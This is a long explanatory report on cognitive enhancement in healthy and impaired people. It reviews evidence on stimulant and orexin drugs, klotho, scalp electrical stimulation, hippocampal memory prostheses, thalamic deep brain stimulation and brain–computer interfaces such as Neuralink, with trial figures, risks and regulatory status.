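One possible answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is a minor one for most people in rich countries. Modern life also rewards abilities that were useless until recently, such as concentrating on a written page for hours. Another possible answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, while people also want other things, including clear thinking in old age. Evolution may also have been unable to make the improvement. Natural selection works through small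 changes that must each be useful or at least harmless, so it can't make a large redesign that would help only when complete. It is also slow to adapt to recent conditions.

Iodised salt passes this test easily, because no mutation can supply an element missing from the soil. Modafinil for tired people also passes, because feeling sleepy at night was probably useful before artificial light but is much less useful to a doctor on a night shift. But Kay and colleagues warn that long-term sleep loss is linked to depression and the loss of nerve cells, and a drug that hides tiredness may do nothing to prevent that.

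The drugs help rested people least, as Algernon's law predicts. They also slowed people down in the chess and knapsack trials. According to Cools and Arnsten, methylphenidate seems to make the contents of working memory more stable and harder to update. They suggest that the best chemical state for focused work such as mathematics differs from the best state for creative work. If so, no single level of dopamine is ideal for everything, and a pill that improves one kind of thinking may worsen another.

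This is still weak evidence for the law in general. Chemists did not design these drugs to raise intelligence, and all of them act on the same few messengers. Healthy people also differ by 30 IQ points or more with no obvious harm to the higher scorers, so evolution has not pushed everyone to a limit. The argument is a good reason to doubt that a single pill will produce a large gain in a healthy, rested young adult. It is a weaker reason to doubt treatments for ageing or methods that are very unlike a mutation.

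### Orexin drugs and klotho

The next wakefulness drugs will probably act on orexin, a brain chemical that keeps people awake. People with type 1 narcolepsy have lost most of the brain cells that make it. Modafinil seems to activate the orexin system indirectly, while the new drugs, called orexin agonists, directly activate one of orexin's receptors.

The most advanced orexin drug is oveporexton, from the Japanese company Takeda. In an eight-week trial published in 2025, 112 people with type 1 narcolepsy took the drug or a placebo and then tried to stay awake in a quiet, dim room. People on the best doses stayed awake more than 20 minutes longer than before treatment, while the placebo group did not improve. In July 2025 Takeda reported that two larger trials had also succeeded and said it would apply for approval by March 2026. Takeda had stopped testing an earlier orexin drug after some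 patients developed signs of liver damage.

These trials tested patients who lack orexin, so the drugs were treating a deficiency. Takeda has also tested orexin agonists in sleep-deprived healthy volunteers, mainly to see whether the drugs kept them awake. Because these drugs work by promoting wakefulness, they will probably help tired people much more than rested ones, as modafinil does.

Klotho, a more unusual candidate, is a protein made mostly in the kidneys, and its level in the blood falls with age. Mice genetically engineered to make more of it live longer and do better on tests of learning and memory. In 2023 Dena Dubal of the University of California, San Francisco, and her colleagues reported that a single low-dose injection improved the memory of old rhesus monkeys for at least two weeks. Higher doses did not improve memory.

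Most ancestral humans died before old age could affect how many children they had, so there was little selection for high klotho levels late in life. A gain in old monkeys therefore fits Algernon's law better than a gain in young ones. It is much less certain that klotho would help people, and a treatment that restored an older person's memory might not help a healthy 25-year-old.

### Risks, law and how many people use the drugs

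Nearly all the trials in healthy people used one dose or a few, so they provide little evidence about taking the drugs for years. In the exam trial, methylphenidate raised blood pressure. Roberts and colleagues note that it also has a high potential for abuse and that an overdose can cause hallucinations, paranoia and seizures. Modafinil is less addictive and less dangerous in overdose, though very large amounts cause anxiety, tremor and insomnia. Its US label also warns that it can cause rare, severe skin reactions and make hormonal contraceptives less effective.

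Methylphenidate and amphetamine are controlled drugs in most countries, and obtaining them without a prescription is illegal. The rules for modafinil are looser. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that modafinil needs a prescription in Britain, Canada, Germany and Australia but is not a controlled drug there. In 1999 the United States placed it in Schedule IV, a category for drugs with a lower risk of abuse. Sports authorities ban all three drugs in competition, and the World Chess Federation adopted an anti-doping code in 2014. Prescription rules are difficult to enforce because, as *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* reports, websites sell methylphenidate to British customers without a prescription.

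Estimates of how many people use the drugs for enhancement vary widely. *Beyond attention* cites a global survey in which 14% of respondents had taken a prescription drug to improve their thinking in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. The survey is an online questionnaire about drug use that people choose to fill in, so it probably overstates use among the general public. Repantis and colleagues cite a representative survey of American adults in which 2.1% had misused a prescription stimulant in the past year, and 78% of those gave better thinking as a reason. Sambeth and colleagues report that in surveys of students, 4% to 8% take stimulants such as methylphenidate, and 10% to 20% take some kind of drug to improve their exam results.

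## Electrical stimulation of the brain through the scalp

Stimulant drugs act on the whole brain, whereas electrodes on the scalp let researchers aim a weak current roughly at one region and switch it on only while someone practises a skill. The equipment is cheap and the side effects are usually mild. But the scalp and skull keep out most of the current, and in healthy adults the average benefit is small and clearest on the tasks they practise. US regulators have approved headsets for home use, but only to treat depression.

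### Where the current goes

In transcranial direct-current stimulation (tDCS), a small device passes a steady current of 1 to 2 milliamps (mA) through the head, from a positive electrode (the anode) to a negative one (the cathode). A nerve cell fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The current shifts this voltage slightly without making the cell fire (Timashkov, Andreev and colleagues, 2026, *The inconsistent effects of tDCS in rehabilitation and cognitive enhancement*). Cells near the anode usually become a little easier to trigger, and cells near the cathode a little harder.

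Random-noise stimulation uses similar electrodes, but the current fluctuates unpredictably, up to 640 times a second. One theory is that the noise helps weak signals get through. For example, if a cell fires when its input reaches 10 units, a signal of 9 units alone won't trigger it. If noise adds a random amount between −2 and +2, the total reaches 10 about a quarter of the time, and the cell fires. A signal of 5 units would still be too weak.

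Magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head to produce brief magnetic pulses, which pass through the skull and create currents strong enough to make brain cells fire. It is more precise than the electrical methods, but the forced firing can disrupt the task the person is doing. The electrical methods are therefore easier to combine with practice, and they also cost less.

Soft tissue and skull diverted about 75% of the electrical current applied to the scalp before it reached the brain, according to measurements in rats and human cadavers by Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues (2018) in *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits*. In living rats, the electric field inside the brain had to reach about 1 volt per metre (V/m) to change how often cells fired.

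Huang, Liu and colleagues measured electric fields in the brains of ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls (*Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain*, 2017). At 2 mA, the usual maximum, the field peaked at about 0.8 V/m, and over wider areas it reached only 0.28 V/m. These figures include the team's *Correction* (2018), which doubled the original measurements because they had misread how the stimulator reports its current. The usual dose therefore falls short of the rat threshold almost everywhere in the brain. Vöröslakos and colleagues estimate that affecting human brain circuits reliably and immediately would take at least 4 to 6 mA.

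A weaker current might still have an effect over a longer period, for example by changing how connections between neurons strengthen during half an hour of practice. It might also work indirectly, by stimulating nerves in the skin or through the placebo effect.

### Why results differ between people

The fluid around the brain conducts electricity well, so a thick layer of it carries current away from the cells underneath. Skull thickness and the depth of the brain's folds also matter. According to the modelling study *Anatomical Characteristics Predict Response to Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, the same dose produces electric fields whose standard deviation across people is about 36% of the average. If the average were 0.30 V/m and the values followed a bell curve, about one person in six would get less than 0.19 V/m and one in six more than 0.41 V/m. Small errors in placing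 the electrodes add to the differences, and in setups that target a small area they cut the current at the target by 26% to 30%, according to a study that Timashkov and colleagues cite.

Anodal stimulation may also help less, or even have the opposite effect, if cells in the target area are already easy to trigger, much as a stimulant drug can push someone past their ideal dopamine level.

Some of these apparent differences between people may be measurement noise. Timashkov and colleagues describe an experiment in which 53 people received both anodal and cathodal stimulation over the part of the brain that controls movement. Only 36% responded as textbooks predict, with brain cells becoming more excitable after anodal stimulation and less excitable after cathodal. Another 21% showed the reverse, 38% became more excitable after both, and 5% became less excitable after both. If increases and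 decreases were equally likely and occurred at random, 25% of people would fall into each group. Another study in their review found that the same person's response varied a lot between sessions. Researchers who want to tailor the current to each person first need to show that each person responds consistently.

### From early promise to small effects

Early studies reported that direct current over the prefrontal cortex improved working memory. Others applied random noise stimulation during arithmetic training. In one, *Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task*, Popescu, Krause and colleagues (2016) gave people five days of training with real or sham (fake) stimulation. They stimulated the prefrontal cortex for the first three days, then the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, for the last two, because people rely more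 on the parietal area once they start remembering answers instead of working them out. *Transcranial random noise stimulation and cognitive training to improve learning and cognition* (Looi, Lim and colleagues, 2017) reported that random noise had improved both the results of training and their transfer to other material in healthy adults.

The first major setback came in 2015, when Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions of direct current in healthy people and found little reliable effect on thinking. Supporters could reply that one session is too short and that stimulation should work best alongside training.

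Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* by pooling 23 randomised trials. In these trials, healthy adults all did the same training, some with real direct current and some with sham. The table shows how much the real current added, in standard deviations.

| Working memory tests | Studies | Added effect | 95% confidence interval |
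|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 23 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Tests people had practised | 9 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.67 |
| Tests people had not practised | 19 | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Any test, at a later follow-up | 10 | 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.36 |

Like brain training alone, the current seems to help most with the trained task, although the gap between practised and unpractised tests could be due to chance. The unpractised tests also measured working memory, and some closely resembled the training, so the results are not evidence of a gain in general intelligence.

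The quality of the trials is also a problem. Wang and colleagues split the results into 40 sets and rated only one as having a low risk of bias. They also cite large, careful trials in which training helped but real current did not consistently add to the gains, and a preregistered study (one with its plan fixed in advance) in which stimulation did not improve visual working memory.

### Why the early studies looked better

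Small samples explain much of the difference, as they did for brain training. Suppose the true effect is 0.19 SD and a laboratory gives 24 people real current and 24 people sham stimulation. The groups would have to differ by about 0.58 SD for the result to be statistically significant, which would happen only about one time in ten. Every study that found a significant benefit would then overstate the true effect at least threefold, and if journals published mostly those studies, the method would look more effective than it is.

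Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that journals had favoured positive results. But 23 studies are too few for a sensitive check, and the team did not search trial registries or preprint servers, where unpublished results are more likely to appear. The 2025 meta-analysis *Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Treatment of Depression* did find signs of publication bias in depression research.

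Participants can also guess which treatment they are getting. A sham device usually turns the current on for less than a minute and then fades it out, so that people feel the same tingling at the start. In a depression trial described in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), 78% of the people with the real device thought it was real after ten weeks, as did 59% of those with the sham. Skin redness may have helped people guess, because 64% of the real group reported it, compared with 19% of the sham group.

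People who thought their device was real tended to improve more. Those who had a sham device but thought it was real improved by 8.6 points on a depression scale, compared with 7.2 for those who had a real device but thought it was fake. Some people may have guessed they had the real device because they felt better, so the guesses don't prove a placebo effect. Correcting for the guesses reduced the device's estimated benefit slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.1. Tests of thinking are less subjective than ratings of mood, but people who expect to do well may still try harder.

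### Random noise during maths practice

In 2025, the group of Roi Cohen Kadosh, a neuroscientist at the University of Surrey, published an experiment on 72 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 in Oxford (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 24, which received random noise stimulation over the prefrontal cortex, the same stimulation over the parietal cortex, or sham stimulation. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was getting real current.

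Everyone practised two kinds of unfamiliar arithmetic for 30 minutes a day over five days. In the calculation problems, they learned a rule and used it to work out each answer. In the drill problems, they memorised the answers without knowing the rule. The researchers measured how quickly people gave correct answers.

At the start of training, the frontal group solved calculation problems 536 milliseconds faster than the sham group (95% confidence interval 144 to 928), a gain of about 17% on the starting time of about 3,150 milliseconds in the researchers' statistical model. The gap shrank by about 83 milliseconds a day in the model, which would leave only 120 to 200 milliseconds by the fifth day. This shrinkage narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but if it is real, the current gave people an early advantage that mostly disappeared during training.

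The parietal group was 343 milliseconds faster than the sham group, a difference that could be due to chance. The two stimulated groups differed by less than 200 milliseconds, so the trial is weak evidence that the frontal site is better. Neither site reliably helped with the drill problems, although an earlier study with the same tasks had reported a benefit on them.

Before training, the researchers scanned the participants at rest to measure functional connectivity, meaning how closely activity in the frontal and parietal areas rose and fell together. In the sham group, people with stronger connectivity did better at calculation. Among people who received frontal stimulation, those with weak connectivity did at least as well as those with strong connectivity. This is another case of baseline dependence, and if the result holds up, frontal stimulation would narrow the gap between fast and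 slow learners.

This result needs repeating in a larger sample, because only 24 people received frontal stimulation. The current also did not reliably change levels of two brain chemicals, GABA, which quiets nerve cells, and glutamate, which excites them, although the researchers had expected it to. In a further analysis, frontal stimulation made calculation worse for people whose GABA had fallen and whose connectivity had risen over the week. Stimulation might therefore harm some people, but this analysis divided an already small group.

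Stimulation didn't measurably improve working memory. Zacharopoulos and colleagues suspect that it helped people keep their attention on a demanding task, which would explain why it didn't help with the easier drill problems. They did not test how long the gain lasts or whether it would help students in a classroom.

### Reaching deeper into the brain

The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, lies deep in the brain. Ordinary scalp currents spread over several centimetres and are usually strongest near the surface, so it is hard to stimulate the hippocampus without also affecting the tissue above it. Implanted electrodes can reach it, but they require surgery.

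Temporal interference uses two currents that alternate too fast for nerve cells to follow, for instance at 2,000 and 2,010 cycles per second. Where they overlap, the strength of the combined current rises and falls at the difference between the two frequencies, here ten times a second, which is slow enough for cells to follow. Researchers can place the overlap deep in the brain by moving the electrodes. In a small 2023 study, Ines Violante, Nir Grossman and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus this way improved healthy volunteers' memory for pairs of faces and names, the only kind of memory they tested.

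Vöröslakos and colleagues tried another way of aiming the current, sending very short pulses through several pairs of electrodes in turn. A nerve cell adds up input over about 5 to 20 milliseconds, so cells where the current paths cross receive the combined effect. In rats, this changed firing more on the targeted side of the brain than on the other side.

Focused ultrasound can reach a smaller target than either method. A curved device sends sound waves through the skull so that they meet in an area a few millimetres wide, where the pressure changes how cells behave. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it at the brain area that handles touch, and healthy volunteers became better at telling two nearby touches apart. This shows that ultrasound can alter perception, but it is far from showing that ultrasound can improve reasoning.

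### Headsets for use at home

On 8 December 2025 the FDA approved the FL-100, a headset from the Swedish company Flow Neuroscience that delivers 2 mA of direct current. It was the first home brain stimulator for depression to receive premarket approval, the agency's strictest form of review (journal editorial, *US FDA approves home-delivered tDCS for treating depression*, 2025). It is for adults with moderate to severe depression who have not already tried several drugs without improvement. American sales began in September 2026, by prescription only (Pennic, 2026, *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder*). The FDA approved a second home device for depression, Neurolief's Proliv Rx, in January 2026 (Boyle, 2026, *Neuromodulation for MDD heads home*).

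In Flow's trial of 174 people, scores on a standard depression scale fell by 9.4 points over ten weeks with the real headset and 7.1 with the sham. The FDA called the benefit modest and noted that experts disagree about how large a difference on this scale matters to patients. It also cited a Brazilian trial of the same headset in 210 people, which found no significant benefit over sham after six weeks. But that trial was too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as Flow's trial found.

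Many people in rich countries can already afford the headset. In Britain anyone can buy it without a prescription for £399 or rent it for £79 a month, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA clears first at-home device for depression*. Timashkov and colleagues note that companies also sell stimulation devices directly to consumers, and that regulation has not kept up. They cite concerns about unknown long-term effects and about pressure to use the devices in competitive schools and workplaces.

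A healthy person who buys a headset to think better would be relying on the small and uncertain gains in the working memory trials. The known side effects are mostly skin irritation and headaches, and two people in Flow's trial got mild burns after using dried-out pads. In the same trial, 14% of people with the real headset had trouble concentrating during stimulation, compared with 4% of those with the sham.

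## Implants that stimulate memory circuits

Electrodes implanted in the brain can stimulate the hippocampus directly, which currents through the scalp can hardly do. In small trials, stimulating memory circuits this way has helped some patients remember pictures, words or events from their own lives, but it has made other patients' memory worse. The people who gained most usually had poor memories already. All the patients had epilepsy or a serious brain injury, so the trials provide little evidence about healthy people. Other implants, such as Neuralink's, read signals for movement or speech and are not designed to improve memory.

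Most of this research depends on people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons put thin electrodes deep into their brains to find out where the seizures start. While the electrodes are in place, some patients agree to take memory tests.

### How a memory prosthesis works

When someone sees something new, cells in the hippocampus fire in a pattern that helps to store it. Signals pass from one part of the hippocampus, CA3, to another, CA1, which sends them on to the rest of the brain. A memory prosthesis records the activity in CA3 and stimulates CA1 with the pattern that successful storage would have produced there.

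Researchers first record individual cells in both areas while the patient does a memory task. They then fit a mathematical model to the trials the patient got right. The model uses the recent firing of the CA3 cells to predict when the CA1 cells will fire. Suppose that when cell A in CA3 fires and cell B fires 20 milliseconds later, a certain CA1 cell usually fires 10 milliseconds after that. The model would include this pattern, along with many others involving more cells.

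In a later session the patient does the task again with new pictures. When each picture appears, the model uses live CA3 signals to calculate what CA1 should do, and the device sends weak pulses in that pattern to the CA1 electrodes for about four seconds. The device does not stimulate during the memory test, so any benefit must come from storing the picture better. Researchers do not yet know whether the pulses create a memory or only strengthen one that is already forming.

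### The hippocampal trials

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported the first human results in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. According to Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), eight epilepsy patients took part. In one task, they saw a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five others. Stimulation improved their performance by 37%. In the other, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35%.

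These percentages are relative to the patients' scores without stimulation, so the same percentage can describe different improvements. A 35% gain could take someone from 40% of answers correct to 54%, or from 60% to 81%. People with good memories have less room to improve on an easy test, and nobody who starts above 74% can gain 35%, because their score would exceed 100%.

The same group later published scores for 24 patients (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*). The table shows the share of pictures the patients recognised correctly after a delay. The control pattern was either random or meant for a different kind of picture.

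| Patients' memory before surgery | Patients | No stimulation | Control pattern | Intended pattern | Gain over no stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 12 | 61.9% | 56.4% | 75.5% | 13.6 points (22%) |
| Normal | 12 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 83.0% | 6.9 points (9%) |

The control pattern did not help either group on average, which suggests that the timing of the pulses matters. But in one version of the experiment, the researchers left out the pictures of buildings because stimulation had always made patients worse at remembering them, so the true average gain is probably smaller than the table shows.

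The version with the buildings problem used a simpler method (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded neurons in 14 epilepsy patients as they looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. For each patient, they worked out a fixed firing pattern for each category and removed whatever the categories had in common. They then stimulated the brain with a category's pattern while the patient looked at a new picture, such as the "animal" pattern for a new animal, and tested recognition 15 to 75 minutes later.

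Across 67 combinations of patient and category, stimulation significantly improved memory in 9 and worsened it in 5. When the researchers deliberately used the pattern for the wrong category, memory improved in 7 combinations and worsened in 9. The right pattern worked somewhat better than the wrong one, but the difference is too small to show that the device was reinforcing the idea of an animal or a tool.

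Each combination had only six or seven stimulated trials and about eleven unstimulated ones. Roeder and colleagues calculate that a test this small has about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. They could not run many more trials without exhausting the patients.

The patients with impaired memory improved most. Five of the six who received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory who received it on both sides improved. The effects of some drugs and scalp currents depend on baseline ability in the same way, but a group of four is too small to rule out a benefit for people with good memories.

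### Stimulating only when memory is failing

Michael Kahana's group at the University of Pennsylvania uses a closed-loop system, which monitors brain activity and stimulates the brain only when it is storing information badly. The system does not reproduce the brain's code for a memory.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested this on 25 epilepsy patients in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. The patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction and then recalled as many words as they could. After at least three recording sessions, the researchers trained a program to estimate from each patient's brain activity how likely that patient was to remember the word on the screen. In later sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever the estimate fell below 50%. On some lists it made the same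 estimates without stimulating, to provide a matched comparison.

Given one word a patient later remembered and one the patient forgot, the program would pick the remembered one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, an area on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. Stimulating other areas did not help and may have done slight harm.

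The patients in the lateral temporal group had remembered about 26% of words in the recording sessions, or roughly three out of twelve. A 15% improvement would raise that to about 30%, which is only about half a word more per list even if every word benefited. The result was also close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = 0.04 in the main analysis).

Later studies support this target but narrow it. Kucewicz, Berry and colleagues, in *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance* (2018), compared four brain areas in 22 patients and found that stimulation improved memory only when applied to the lateral temporal area. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that stimulating the same area helped specifically when the electrodes were near white matter, the fibres that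 connect distant parts of the brain. Doctors had placed the electrodes to find seizures, so many patients had none in the best position, and a purpose-built implant might do better.

### Why stimulation can make memory worse

In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported that stimulating the entorhinal region, the main route into the hippocampus, improved spatial memory. The study had seven patients, according to the review *Neuroprosthetics*. In 2016 Jacobs, Miller and colleagues tried to establish the effect more thoroughly in *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*. They stimulated the entorhinal region or the hippocampus 50 times a second while patients learned locations or words. Memory got worse on both kinds of task, by 20% to 50% according to Roeder and colleagues' 2024 summary.

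A more recent experiment, *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, had a similar result. Researchers stimulated the hippocampus at the same rate of 50 pulses a second while 30 patients briefly held images in mind. The patients became slower and less accurate, and cells that normally keep firing to hold an image in mind fired less selectively.

These findings may be compatible with Hampson's. Steady stimulation at 50 pulses a second isn't timed to the cells' activity and probably masks their signals, while the prosthesis delivers at most 20 pulses a second on any electrode and times them to the patient's own neural activity. Roeder and colleagues suggest that the lower rate may partly explain why it works. But random pulses at these low rates also worsened memory in the five patients who received them in the 2024 study, so a prosthesis with a poor model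 could do harm.

### Thalamic stimulation after brain injury

A serious head injury can leave the brain underactive for years. Nicholas Schiff of Weill Cornell Medicine and his colleagues target the central lateral nucleus, a small part of the thalamus deep in the brain that helps keep the outer layers alert. Surgeons place electrodes there and run wires under the skin to a battery in the chest. The device stimulates the brain for 12 hours a day.

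In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation in traumatic brain injury* (2023), Schiff's group implanted electrodes in six people with moderate to severe injuries, and five completed the study. The main test was part B of the trail-making test, in which people join numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as they can. All five got faster, by 15% to 52%. People often get faster at this test just by repeating it, and the trial had no untreated group.

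The researchers had planned to deal with that problem by switching off half the devices at random, without telling the participants which ones. Two people refused to risk losing the treatment, and only one of the three who took part had the device switched off. That person was 34% slower after three weeks, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). The result is encouraging, but one person could slow down for many other reasons.

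Choi, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation*, then tested the same five people's memory of events in their own lives. Participants saw 36 prompts and had 15 seconds after each to recall a specific event. The researchers report an average improvement of 45.9%, but the individual scores show that this average means little.

| Participant | Events recalled before treatment | Average during treatment | Extra events | Percentage gain |
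|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 21 | 34 | 13 | 62% |
| P3 | 9 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 19% |
| P4 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 38% |
| P5 | 17 | 19 | 2 | 12% |
| P6 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 100% |

P6 had the largest percentage gain because the starting score was so low, but still recalled fewer events during treatment than P1, P3, P4 or P5 did before treatment. The increase in the number of events recalled was almost four times as large for P1 as for P6. Without P1, the average gain was about 2.6 events out of 36.

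The participants also knew they were receiving treatment, and the device was on for some tests and off for others. P1's device was off during both tests, so either the benefit outlasts the stimulation or something else caused the gain. Choi and colleagues argue that practice is unlikely to explain the gain, because 18 healthy adults who repeated a related memory interview did not systematically improve.

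### Devices in development

IEEE Pulse reported in 2016 that DARPA, the US military's research agency, aimed to demonstrate an implantable memory device in patients by 2018, and that the start-up Kernel had announced plans for one to help people with diseases such as Alzheimer's. DARPA funded the Hampson trial, but its patients were in hospital for epilepsy monitoring and did not take a device home. The 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses* still describes memory implants as "largely exploratory".

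The company closest to a product seems to be Nia Therapeutics in Boston. Its implant records from 60 channels in four brain regions and stimulates the lateral temporal cortex, where stimulation worked for Kahana's group. In January 2026 the company published its first tests in a living brain, according to Medical Device Network. In March it announced that the FDA had given the implant "breakthrough" status for memory loss after moderate to severe brain injury. That status speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval, and the company still had to apply for permission to start its first human trial, as Law (2026) reported in *Nia Therapeutics plans FIH memory loss implant trial after FDA green light*.

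Even for patients, the market may stay small. Thalamic stimulation will probably suit only selected people with a good chance of recovery because the surgery is so invasive, according to the 2026 review *Neuromodulation to Promote Recovery Following Traumatic Brain Injury*.

### What a healthy person would gain and risk

No trial appears to have implanted electrodes in a healthy volunteer to improve memory. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) treats such implants as a future prospect that raises questions about privacy, autonomy and inequality.

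The closest evidence comes from the 12 epilepsy patients with normal memory, whose scores on the picture test rose from 76.1% to 83.0% with stimulation. Their scores without stimulation had a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points, so the gain is a little under half a standard deviation. That would be a large effect for a stimulant drug, but it is a gain on one narrow test. In an IQ battery of ten equally weighted tests, it would add only about one point to the total. The gain also depends on the device being on while the person is learning. People can already use a phone to keep track of which pictures they have seen, and nobody has tested whether stimulation helps them learn a language or understand a textbook.

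The operation can cause bleeding in the brain, infection or damage to the tissue along the electrode's path. Rates vary between hospitals, but about one in 100 deep brain stimulation patients dies or is left with a lasting disability because of bleeding. At that rate, if a million healthy people had the surgery, bleeding would kill or permanently disable about 10,000. The hippocampal results suggest that recipients might need electrodes on both sides of the brain, and they would need further operations to replace batteries or faulty parts.

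The long-term risks are less clear. Tu (2026) reviewed the safety of implanted brain–computer interfaces and found that the studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and do not follow them consistently for long enough. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any of the current designs as generally safe. One of the six participants in the thalamic trial left early. The 2023 paper attributes this to her not following the study's rules, but Choi and colleagues report that she had the device removed for safety reasons.

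A person with a severe memory disorder might reasonably accept these risks for a modest improvement. A healthy person would face the same brain surgery with much less to gain, so an ethics committee would probably not approve a trial of today's devices for enhancement. That could change if engineers found a much safer way to reach the hippocampus, or if trials in patients produced far larger gains than they have so far.

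## Neuralink and other brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine, or sends signals back into the brain. The best known comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016. Its implant lets some paralysed people move a cursor about as fast as other people do with a mouse. Unlike the memory implants, it is not designed to improve anything the brain does. Musk also expects a fast enough connection to computers to make healthy people smarter, but most mental work is limited by the speed of thinking, which a faster connection would not change.

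### How the implant works

A surgeon opens a small hole in the skull, and a robot inserts flexible threads carrying about 1,000 electrodes into the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement. The implant sits in the hole and sends its data out wirelessly. A spinal injury cuts the route from the brain to the muscles, but the motor cortex still becomes active when the person tries to move.

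When a nerve cell near an electrode fires, the voltage there jumps for about a thousandth of a second. The implant detects these jumps, called spikes, and a program called a decoder turns them into cursor movements. To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to imagine following a moving target, so they know which movement the person intended at each moment.

A cell might fire 20 times a second at rest, 30 when the person means to move right at full speed and 10 when they mean to move left. If it fires 25 times, the best guess is a move to the right at half speed. A single cell's firing varies a lot by chance, so the decoder combines many cells. If their random errors are independent, 100 equally informative cells give about a tenth of the error of one cell. This is the main reason companies want more electrodes.

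As *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* points out, Neuralink's Telepathy device decodes commands such as "move the cursor" or "click", although its name suggests an exchange of thoughts.

### From one patient to a pivotal trial

Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second by having the person select highlighted squares on a grid, one after another. A correct selection is worth more bits on a larger grid because it rules out more alternatives, and each mistake cancels a correct selection. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, one selection is worth about 10 bits, so a score of 8 bits per second means a net 48 correct selections a minute.

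Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later 8.0, while Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with a mouse. Between his two results, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and his score fell to about 2. The company recovered the loss by changing the software to make better use of the remaining signals. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, Musk said that only 10% to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. The same article reports that three people reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second with an earlier, wired device in a 2017 Stanford study.

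Another participant passed 10 bits per second in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). These are the best scores of selected people, and most of the information about them comes from the company rather than peer-reviewed papers.

Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026, Reuters reported. By November 2026 it had more than 30, and the FDA had given it permission to start LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. A pivotal trial is a large, late-stage study used to support an application to sell a device. LINK is open to some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has approved the trial but not the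 implant. Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

### Typing and speaking through an implant

Writing with a cursor is slow, and researchers have had more success decoding the movements people use to communicate. In handwriting and typing systems, the person tries to write letters or press keys with a paralysed hand. In speech systems, electrodes record from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and voice box. A program estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

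Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that one person with a spinal cord injury typed 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. An earlier handwriting system had reached 90 characters a minute. The best-known speech results come from three Californian groups: Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford, in 2023; Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), also in 2023; and Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, in 2024.

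| System | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted typing | 22 | 1.6% |
| Speech, Stanford | 62 | 24% |
| Speech, UCSF | 78 | 25% |
| Speech, Davis | 32 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | |

The two fastest speech systems got about one word in four wrong, which makes many sentences hard to follow. The UCSF system also had a vocabulary of only about 1,000 words, compared with 125,000 for the Stanford and Davis systems. The Davis participant, a man with ALS, set his own pace in real conversations and used the system for more than 240 hours. Speaking 32 accurate words a minute is a large gain for someone who has lost their speech, but people who can talk already do so almost five times as fast.

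### Other designs, with and without surgery

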